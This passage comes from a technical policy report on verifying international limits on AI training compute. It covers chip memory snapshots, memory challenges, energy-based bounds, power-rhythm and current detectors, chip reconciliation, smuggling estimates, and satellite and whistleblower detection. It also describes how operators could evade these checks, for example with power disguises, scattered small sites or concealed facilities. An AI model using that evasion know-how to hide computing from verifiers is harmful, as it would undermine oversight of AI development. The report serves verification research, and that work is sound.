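and report the totals twice a year to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors. Customers could stay below a limit by spreading their work over several providers, so the providers would probably have to share information. The method suits a regulator that trusts the cloud company and wants to check its customers. It doesn't suit a verifier that suspects the company itself, because the company supplies every number in the formula.

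### Random snapshots of the chips' memory

Shavit's design would let a verifier check how chips spent their time without rerunning every job. During training, each chip holds a piece of a large model's weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause training, hash this piece and store the hash where the owner cannot change it. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the developer would have to supply a training record that produces exactly the hashed weights, and the verifier would replay parts of the record.

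If a secret run uses a share u of the chips and inspectors check k chips, they find at least one snapshot of the run with probability

P = 1 − (1 − u·(1 − e^(−f·t)))^k.

Here f is the average number of snapshots per day and t is the number of days between inspections. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, 1 − e^(−f·t) is 0.95, so 95% of the chips in the run would hold a snapshot of it.

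Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to check to find a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which 314 chips could complete in a year at peak speed. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, they would have to check 771 a year for a 90% chance of finding the run. If there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, they would have to check about 232,000 a year to find a run of that size anywhere. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

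The firmware cannot easily distinguish training a model from other work, such as simulating the climate. Until someone solves this problem, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* allows some chips to run without snapshots. The guarantee doesn't cover these chips, so they belong to the unverified remainder. Exempting 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster would leave 1,000 chips unverified, enough for three of the example's runs each year.

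Like chip signatures, snapshots depend on firmware that the owner cannot replace, so inspectors would also have to check the sampled chips for tampering.

### Slow jobs and idle chips

Replaying a declared job shows that it gives the declared result, but the job may have used the chips for longer than necessary. Scher and Thiergart give the example of ordinary training, which often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later. The hardware then does more operations than the job requires, and a developer might use the difference to cover secret work.

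Suppose a developer declares that a job took ten hours, and the verifier reruns it on the same type of chip in eight. The two-hour difference is 20% of the declared time, about five times the 3.9% that a run of 10²⁵ operations would need in the example. It may have an innocent cause, since programs are often inefficient, but the verifier can still count it as unverified time. The developer can reduce this time by writing faster code or by declaring the cause of the delay in enough detail for the verifier to reproduce it.

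Some evidence avoids this difficulty because it shows what a group of chips cannot have done. Scher and Thiergart propose splitting a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer text requests but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. On its own, a group of 128 chips would need about two and a half years at peak speed to do 10²⁵ operations, no matter how wasteful its declared work is. But the limits would hinder permitted uses that need more bandwidth, such as generating images and video, and they might fail if developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

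Idle time also counts towards the remainder unless the verifier can confirm it. The simplest evidence is a disconnected power supply, which inspectors can check directly. But developers usually want to keep spare chips ready for busy hours, and a chip on standby draws power. An idle Nvidia A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts in measurements by Kimpson and colleagues, depending on what it had done just before.

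### Leaving no room in memory

A secret model also needs memory, which a verifier can try to fill. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested such a memory challenge on an H100. It works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a large block of random data, which the chip has to keep in its own fast memory.
2. At a random moment, the verifier sends a fresh random number.
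3. The chip combines this number with the block in a hash computation that reads the data in an unpredictable order, and returns the result.
4. The verifier checks the result and how long it took.

If the operator has moved the block to the host computer's slower memory, the right answer arrives late. With a 60-gigabyte block, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which made it easy to tell whether the block had been moved. When the researchers ran a language model with 72 billion weights on the same chip, the model and the block did not both fit, so part of the block moved to slower memory, causing a detectable delay.

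The challenge used little extra power and hardly slowed the declared model, but the block took up memory that the model could otherwise have used. A 60-gigabyte block also leaves 20 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of fast memory free. The free memory on 24 such chips could hold the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, at one byte per weight. To leave no free space, the verifier could ask for a hash that covers the declared model's committed weights and random data in all the remaining memory.

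Monfared and colleagues also use small rounding differences between chip types to check which type gave the answer. This rules out help from a different type of chip but not from an identical one. In a cluster of identical chips, the verifier would therefore have to challenge all of them at once, so that none has spare memory to help another.

A memory wipe is a challenge whose block fills the entire memory, destroying whatever was there. A verifier could demand one whenever a group of chips switches from one declared job to another. Wiping 100,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would take 8 petabytes of random data. The wipe would interrupt a secret job, but the operator could restart it from a copy on disk, so the verifier would also have to wipe or inspect the storage. Monfared and colleagues tested challenges but not wipes, so how well wipes would work in practice is unknown.

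The same researchers also tested puzzles that keep the chip's processors busy. Solving them took longer when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models caused longer delays. Continuous puzzles use a lot of power and slow down declared work, so they are better suited to chips that the operator declares idle.

Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators and did not measure how often the tests raise false alarms or miss violations. The tests also run on the operator's own hardware, as Kimpson and colleagues point out. That is one reason to look for sensors the operator does not control.

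### What an energy reading can exclude

Every operation uses energy, and a verifier can install its own meter on the power cable without touching the chips. But the verifier can't count operations by dividing the total energy by a fixed amount per operation, because the energy per operation varies widely. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of the difference came from the number format, and the values being multiplied changed the energy by a factor of nearly two.

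They derived how much hidden computing can go unnoticed despite a perfect meter. Over some period, the chip uses the energy

E = r·D + q·X + O.

D is the number of declared operations and X the number of hidden ones. On average, a declared operation uses energy r and a hidden one uses energy q. O is the overhead, the energy that the hardware uses apart from computing. The verifier knows E and D, but only a range for each of r, q and O.

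An honest operator could have used at most r_max·D + O_max, so the verifier has no reason for suspicion as long as

r·D + q·X + O ≤ r_max·D + O_max.

Solving for X and choosing the values of r, q and O that leave the most room gives

X ≤ [(r_max − r_min)·D + (O_max − O_min)] / q_min.

Dividing by M, the number of operations the chip could do in the declared format during the whole period, turns this into a share of capacity. If h = D/M is the share that the declared work takes up, then

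X/M ≤ h·(r_max − r_min)/q_min + (O_max − O_min)/(q_min·M).

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

X/M ≤ (1 − h)·γ.

γ is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden work's format than in the declared one. The smaller of the two limits is β, the largest hidden share that the meter readings cannot rule out. Declaring more work raises the energy limit, because it gives the hidden work more cover, but it lowers the time limit. The operator decides how much work to declare, so the verifier has to assume the value of h at which the two limits meet.

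For declared work in a 16-bit format on an A100, r ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, and the cheapest hidden operation, in an 8-bit format, costs 0.51. The overhead varies by 41.2 watts once the researchers allow for errors in the energy readings. The chip's peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format and twice that in the 8-bit one, so γ is 2. The limits meet where

2.14·h + 0.26 = 2·(1 − h),

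which gives h = 0.42 and β = 1.16. The meter therefore cannot exclude hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run faster. Even if the operator declares no work at all (h = 0), the overhead term alone leaves room for hidden work of up to 26% of capacity.

The formula assumes that declared and hidden work both use as little energy as possible while overhead is at its lowest, which may not be achievable on one chip. To see how much work could be hidden in practice, the researchers compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 41% of capacity, where the formula allowed 72%. For a verifier that knows only the energy and the declared number format, the worst case therefore lies between 41% and 116% of capacity.

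### How far extra checks lower the bound

The verifier can narrow the ranges with other evidence, such as by rerunning the declared work on its own chips to estimate how much energy that work uses. If the verifier allows for a difference of 0.05 picojoules between its chips and the operator's, β falls to 0.34.

Kimpson and colleagues next looked at the energy used by hidden work. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Computing a layer of a real language model on ordinary text used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. If no useful hidden work uses less energy per operation than that, β falls to 0.071. A chip that is working the whole time also can't have the overhead of a cold one, which lowers β to 0.059.

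The table applies these shares to the cluster of 100,000 chips, and each row adds to the conditions above it. The calculation is illustrative because it applies measurements from single A100 chips to a whole cluster of faster chips and assumes that every chip does as much hidden computing as the bound allows.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden share of capacity | Hidden operations in 30 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
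|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | up to 1.16 (at least 0.41 shown in tests) | up to 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 day |
| Energy cost of the declared work | up to 0.34 | up to 8.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 days |
| Hidden work costs as much as the tested language-model layer | up to 0.071 | up to 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 16 days |
| Overhead is that of a chip in use | up to 0.059 | up to 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 20 days |

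Even with all the extra checks, the hidden work could exceed the European threshold within three weeks. If the verifier could also measure the overhead directly on site, β would fall to 0.030. A month of hidden work would then stay below the threshold, at 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, but six weeks of it would not.

The lower figures also depend on knowing the operator's clock speed, which nobody can yet measure reliably. A chip uses more energy per operation at a higher clock speed because it needs a higher voltage. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the declared work hardly helps, and β stays at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock signal, but Kimpson and colleagues left that for future work.

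They also assume that the declared work took place, which the verifier has to establish by replaying it or by using a record of the traffic at the boundary.

### Recognising training by its rhythm

The bound uses only the total energy, but a meter also records how power changes over time. During large-scale training, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second. Power is high while they compute and lower while they communicate. Answering users' requests doesn't produce this regular pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

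Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter at the edge of a facility could pick up this rhythm. They worked with simulated power data, in which the main job was either training or answering requests and several small training jobs ran in the background. The rhythm of real training drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so their detector follows a moving frequency. It splits a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping stretches and looks for the path through them with the highest score

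V = (1/36) · [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ·Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ].

L measures how strongly the power swings at frequency kⱼ during stretch j, compared with other frequencies in the same stretch. The second sum, weighted by λ, penalises jumps between frequencies. A steady or slowly drifting rhythm scores higher than random fluctuations.

The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would raise a false alarm. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the detector found at least 96% of training runs, even with strong drift. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of runs with moderate drift. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

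They then tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. At 43 of these, the detector still identified training in at least 95% of recordings. The strongest disguise, a variant tested separately, hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. By combining evidence from many recordings over a full day, the verifier caught 87% of the runs that used this disguise, with a target of one false alarm per 1,000 honest days. Most of the remaining runs would have escaped however long the verifier watched.

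The disguise also made training less efficient. In an experiment with a small language model of 30 million weights, disguised training took 93% more computing to reach the same result. If this held for large models, 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations of hidden training would achieve as much as about 8 × 10²⁴ operations of ordinary training.

The simulation did not include batteries, which could flatten the power swings if placed between the chips and the meter. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the batteries and the chips. Other equipment and some permitted jobs also draw power in regular cycles, so an alarm shows a periodic load but not necessarily training.

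### Comparing a chip with its own recorded behaviour

Sensors closer to the chip pick up much more detail. Kimpson reviews two earlier classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to recognise the kind of work a chip is doing. One uses the current in the power cables and identified training with 97% accuracy on kinds of models it had not seen. The other uses readings from the chip's own software and reached 98%. Detection fell as low as 43% for the software readings and 48% for the current when the classifiers faced disguises missing from their training examples, although a second test of the current raised detection to at least 98%.

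A verifier can record what declared work looks like and treat everything else as suspicious, so it does not have to guess every disguise in advance. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings from a current sensor around its supply cable. Kimpson fitted the detector only to declared work (reading prompts, generating answers and idling) and set the alarm threshold using separate recordings of declared work.

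On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training among declared work, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, although in 47 of them an alarm was already on when the training began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the false alarm rate is uncertain because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The data are compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms an hour while the chip was answering requests.

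The method depends on the reference recordings. If they contained no idle time, the monitor raised an alarm almost every time the chip was idle, so the verifier would notice the mistake. Other faults gave no such warning. When idle time was missing from the recordings used to train the detector but present in those used to set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

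Training in the reference recordings had a similar effect. When it made up about 5% of the threshold recordings, the monitor no longer detected the hardest kind of hidden training. The monitor still detected training that was run openly, so a simple test with known training would not have exposed the fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recordings, spread them over several days and test the monitor with training that closely resembles declared work.

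### Why strong detection and weak bounds are compatible

A sensor on one chip found every hidden episode, whereas an energy meter cannot rule out hidden work larger than the chip's declared capacity. These results are compatible because the two methods measure different things. The energy bound limits the amount of computing, but the same energy can power many low-energy operations or a few high-energy ones. The detectors identify the kind of work, so the verifier does not need to know how much energy an operation uses.

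Recognising what kind of work a chip is doing does not show how much it has done. Kimpson's monitor gave similar scores to hidden training, open training and work unrelated to AI. It also raised an alarm when a training program discarded every update and so produced no model. An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, and the verifier then has to investigate, for instance by requesting the records and replaying them.

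A small secret run could also escape the facility meter. In the simulation, the main training run normally took 90% of the power used for AI work, and the researchers tested shares down to 20%. They set the threshold so that small training jobs, each taking just over 1%, would not normally raise an alarm. A run that took 5.9% of the power would be smaller than any main run they tested but larger than the jobs the detector is meant to ignore. Secret work other than training, such as answering requests with an undeclared model, may have no rhythm for the detector to find.

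A verifier could use both measurements together. The detectors would force a developer to give up the most efficient forms of training, and the energy bound would limit how much other work the developer could hide.

### What nobody has tested at scale

The energy bound comes from tests on single A100 chips, and the researchers relied on the chips' own energy counters because they had no external meter. An external meter would also register cooling and power supply losses, which would widen the range for the overhead. Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for a whole facility, where the operator can distribute declared work over thousands of chips in whatever way best hides undeclared work. They also tested only one chip model, and a verifier's chips may differ from the operator's by more than they assumed.

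The facility detector has never run on power data from a real data centre. The simulated training follows published measurements, but no comparable data were available for the simulated requests. Kimpson and colleagues plan a test with an external meter and many chips, but as of October 2026 they did not have the equipment.

Kimpson's monitor tracked one chip that ran a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models have. A commercial service runs many models under changing load, and the verifier would have to record each kind of work in advance. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A usable system would need far fewer false alarms, or would have to combine readings from many chips before alerting anyone.

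All of these methods only work at a known building, where the verifier can install a meter or challenge the chips. They cannot rule out that the developer trains a secret model somewhere else.

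## Finding clusters that were never declared

Proofs about declared commitments cannot reveal an undeclared cluster, because those commitments contain no entry for it. The verifier also cannot tap cables or read meters at a site it does not know about, so subgoal 2B depends on evidence from outside the declaration.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to gather such evidence. Five need no permission from the suspected state: images from satellites and aircraft, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections, of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and need the state to grant access. The last two, location tracking and automatic reports of prohibited use, need features built into the chips.

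Each method has known weaknesses, but Wasil and colleagues expect the methods to make up for one another's gaps. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of revealing a hidden site, at least one would reveal it 87.5% of the time. In practice, the methods are not fully independent, because strict secrecy at a site weakens several of them at once.

A verifier can search for either the buildings or the chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on the chips, because they come from a narrow supply chain and developers may learn to combine many scattered data centres into one training run.

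### Reconciling chip production with declarations

For each country, the verifier can calculate

U = M − X − R − D.

M is the number of AI chips the country has made or imported, X is the number it has exported, R is the number it has retired, and D is the number it has declared. U is the number of chips unaccounted for.

Suppose a country has made or imported 1,500,000 chips, exported 100,000, retired 50,000 and declared 1,330,000. That leaves 20,000 chips unaccounted for. If the figure for chips made or imported could be wrong by 2% in either direction, the number unaccounted for could be anything from −10,000 to 50,000. An error that small could therefore hide a cluster or suggest one that doesn't exist.

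Production is the easiest term to check. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A verifier could compare the number of finished chips with deliveries of this memory.

Finding out where the chips went is harder. The same paper reports that Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the rest, and smaller or unknown owners hold about 3.4 million. The paper predicts that further tracing will leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

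That limit is far too loose to enforce a computing threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 1,600 chips, or one in every 12,600 worldwide, could do 10²⁵ operations in six months.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained. No court has established what happened to them.

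### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing speed of 660,000 H100s into China, in violation of American export controls. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

The estimate combines two calculations, one of which starts from indictments and press investigations. These allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, with two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, making up 89% of the total. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of all diversion is detected. Dividing by 25% would give 1.1 million, but some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. After discounting for this, Epoch AI gets a median of 530,000. The detection rate is a guess informed by tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it affects the result more than any other input. Epoch AI considers values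 as low as 10% plausible.

The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each one sells, and gives a median of 700,000. It borrows much of its method from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

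The alleged 282,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are roughly a quarter of the computing capacity that China acquired by legal import or domestic production, so the legal total is about 1.2 million. Ignoring exports and retired chips, if China declared exactly that amount today, its declaration would match official records and reconciliation would miss any smuggled chips.

If China declared 1.86 million, the legal total plus the median estimate of smuggling, the best estimate of U would be zero, but the range would run from −370,000 to 940,000. Even if the declaration were complete, the verifier could not rule out a hidden stock almost 600 times the size needed for a six-month run of 10²⁵ operations. A state could declare its smuggled chips, however, particularly if the agreement included an amnesty for past violations of export law.

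A manufacturer can lose track of its chips because its sales records may end with the first buyer. In the Super Micro indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, prosecutors allege that the buyer could not store or use so many servers and that brokers diverted most of them to China.

### Asking chips where they are

A chip could report its own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers around the world send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives after t seconds comes from a chip at most

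d = 200,000 · t / 2

kilometres away. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Several servers together narrow the area.

Network detours and processing add delay, so the true distance is usually much shorter than the maximum distance calculated from the reply time. The method can show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company is not in northern China, but it cannot distinguish a declared building from a hidden one across town, because their reply times would differ by a fraction of a millisecond.

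As with attestation, anyone who extracts the chip's signing key can fake its replies and make the chip appear to be elsewhere. A chip that stops replying may have failed, been switched off or been moved, so an inspector has to find out which. Chips already in use would need a retrofitted security processor or would remain outside the system.

US legislators have proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips. The law could reduce the number of new chips that are unaccounted for, but it would not cover chips that smugglers have already moved.

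### Buildings seen from above

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large AI data centres are hard to hide from satellites because of their cooling equipment. Analysts count the cooling units, estimate how much heat they can remove and work out how many chips the site could hold. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses images, regulatory filings and chip data to estimate one site in Nebraska at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

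As of November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered about 15% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The project was looking only for the largest sites, so the other 85% was not necessarily hidden. Satellite images can also reveal errors in company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and in Tennessee, and finds that construction did not match the published timelines.

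The best evidence on how small a site satellites can find comes from a test of a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in images. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the program found every data centre in its test sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

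Cooling equipment makes large clusters easier to spot than small ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with an array of them stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

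To be useful in a search, the program needs a low false-positive rate as well as a high detection rate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, running it on a million of them would give analysts 10,000 false leads to check.

These results all concern sites that nobody tried to disguise. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

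### Heat and sound from underwater sites

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because computing produces heat that is hard to mask. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would warm the water by about

ΔT = P / (C · v · w · h),

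where P is the waste heat, C the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, v the speed of the current, w the width of the site and h the depth over which the heat mixes.

In a calm lake, 150 megawatts would raise the temperature by 0.7 °C, or by 2.4 °C in summer, when warm surface water does not mix with the deeper layers. Both increases exceed the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C found in the less variable ocean basins. On most open coasts the effect would be smaller than that variation, and satellites would probably miss it.

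Underwater microphones work slightly better. Electrical transformers emit a 100 or 120 hertz hum that a sensor could pick up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound, so inspectors would need sonar images to identify the source.

Teague and colleagues think the best chance of detecting such a site is while it is being built. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site needs, and most broadcast their positions. Repairs would attract attention too, since 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour at the rate Meta saw when training Llama 3. Tracking ships' movements would not detect a cable laid before the tracking began.

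The researchers conclude that underwater sites are an unlikely way to break a treaty. Underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings would be easier to build unnoticed and to maintain, though perhaps easier to find once they are running.

### Electricity records and paperwork

Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility's records can therefore help identify possible undeclared clusters. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts.

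Other electricity customers have demand as flat as an AI cluster's. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Electricity records can narrow a search but rarely identify an AI cluster on their own. They also omit power generated on site, and a foreign verifier usually needs the utility's cooperation to see them.

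Building a cluster leaves records, including permits, contracts and orders for specialised parts. Baker and colleagues suggest asking suppliers of cooling and power equipment as well as chip makers. Customs officials could look for imports that exceed what a region's declared data centres need, and banks could flag unusual purchases. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, lists contract awards at Chinese universities, including one for a facial recognition server. It also warns that exporters do not consistently trace the final users of chips sold through resellers, although US rules require them to.

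Paperwork can be uninformative even when nobody is breaking a rule. For *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025), NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposed data centres in 14 states. In most cases, local officials had signed secrecy agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. Five elected officials said they could not share information with their constituents.

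### How much could stay hidden

Published estimates of the hidden share come mostly from scenario planning. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes a future agreement under which the United States and China monitor each other's AI computing. A comment on the plan quotes the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% range) of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the agreement. The project says its members disagreed about this range.

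Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the matching figure, that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mainly from site size and manufacturers' customer records. A summary by Rodriguez and Cox says that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that a state could declare. All three figures come from the same plan, and nobody has tested them.

The range of 0.1% to 1.4% of today's 20.2 million chips is about 20,000 to 280,000 hidden chips. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about two weeks on 20,000 chips and about one day on 280,000. But Astral Codex Ten reports that a hidden project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. So a hidden share of this size may be tolerable in an agreement meant to keep one side from overtaking the other,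 but it would defeat a fixed limit on training runs.

The limit determines how small a site the verifier has to find. The table assumes a six-month run at the same speed as before and about one kilowatt per chip.

| Limit on training operations | Chips needed | Power | Chance of finding the site from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 160,000 | 160 MW | Good, and concealment is difficult |
| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 16 MW | Good if nobody disguises the site |
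| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 1.6 MW | Poor |
| 10²⁴ | 160 | 0.16 MW | Close to none |

*How to Catch a GPU* lists proposed limits across this whole range. The lowest, 10²⁴, is from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. As algorithms improve, the limit has to fall to stop the same capability, and the sites become harder to find.

### Scattered, rented and home-made computing

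A developer might also spread one training run over many small sites. The draft treaty does not require clusters of up to 16 H100s to register, but it bans networks of them that train together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that the ban would be hard to enforce, because the owner of a small site could deny any connection with the others.

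As a remedy, MIRI proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing capacity is below the limit. In MIRI's simulation, a secret run under this rule costs nearly twice as much and needs five times as many sites. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried.

Each small site is hard to detect, but if a run needs tens of thousands of them, a verifier has many chances to find one. If each of 20,000 sites independently had a one in 10,000 chance of discovery, the verifier would have an 86% chance of finding at least one. It would still have to link that site to the others. Technicians who install and repair the equipment may reveal that link, and MIRI doubts that an operator could keep all of them silent.

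Rented computing is a different problem because the chips are where the records say they are. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese customers use over the internet, a practice US rules generally permit. Reconciliation would count those chips as explained. To find out who uses them and for what, a verifier needs the cloud company's customer records or the accounting methods used for declared clusters.

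Domestic production affects M, the first term of the formula. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has processed tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips. An overhead track carries wafers between two SMIC factories that American export rules treat as separate. If a verifier relied on the host state's production figures and M was understated, the calculation would miss the hidden chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and the number of its lithography machines, which print the circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a secret factory for frontier chips as infeasible for now, because such factories are too large and complex.

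If the parties track every new chip from the factory onwards, they need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins. The draft treaty therefore asks states to use their intelligence services to estimate one another's clusters before it takes effect.

Negotiators faced a similar choice in the talks that led to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, according to War on the Rocks. The two sides could not agree on inspections to settle doubtful cases, and the treaty did not cover underground tests.

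An AI agreement could likewise set its limit according to what the parties can detect. If satellites can reliably find sites of 10,000 chips or more, the limit for a six-month run would be about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the European threshold. To enforce a lower limit, or to find a large disguised site, the parties would need inspectors with the right to visit suspicious sites and people willing to report such sites.

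## What inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers can find

Anyone who works on a secret project could provide evidence about it. An engineer may maintain a second codebase, a researcher may use a model that only insiders know about, and an electrician may have wired a building that is missing from the register. Proofs and network taps might not reveal any of this.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to get at this knowledge, which they call personnel-based layers of verification. Whistleblower programmes encourage employees to report violations. In interviews, employees may reveal violations by accident. National intelligence services look for evidence without asking permission. In principle, each can cover all four subgoals, because every kind of violation needs people:

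| What the developer hides | Who would know |
|---|---|
| A false statement about a declared model or dataset | Researchers who worked on it, managers who ordered the deception, engineers who built it |
| An undeclared run on known chips | The same groups, plus the staff who run the cluster |
| An undeclared cluster | The same groups, plus builders, guards, technicians, suppliers, and finance and legal staff |

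Defeating a technical check also requires people, who could report it. One of the researchers' interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. Another estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could identify most of the leading ones and give each a chance to report.

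### Whistleblowers

If n insiders know about a violation and each independently reports it with probability p, the verifier hears from at least one of them with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

This is the formula for random inventory checks, with insiders in place of checks. The table uses Baker and colleagues' counts of contributors in the papers on two well-known models.

| Insiders | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
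|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 85 (core contributors to GPT-4) | 8% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 287 (all listed contributors to GPT-4) | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 529 (all listed contributors to Llama 3) | 41% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Nobody has measured p, the probability that an insider reports, for a secret AI project, and the assumption that insiders act independently is doubtful. Colleagues share an employer, a government and often a belief that the project is justified, so whatever keeps one silent tends to keep the others silent too. Suppose that half of all secret projects are so well guarded that nobody ever reports, while in the other half each insider reports with probability 2%. The average is still 1%, but 287 insiders would expose only about 50% of the projects, not 94%. Adding more insiders would not raise that figure above 50%.

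The developer also chooses who becomes an insider. Wasil and colleagues name secrecy and a small organisation as the obvious ways to counter whistleblowing. If only 20 of the 287 contributors understood that the work broke the rules, and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 18%.

Baker and colleagues propose letting employees check their employer's declarations, which would allow people who unknowingly took part in a violation to recognise it. An engineer who spent March on a large training run may not know that it was secret, but would notice that it was missing from the March declaration.

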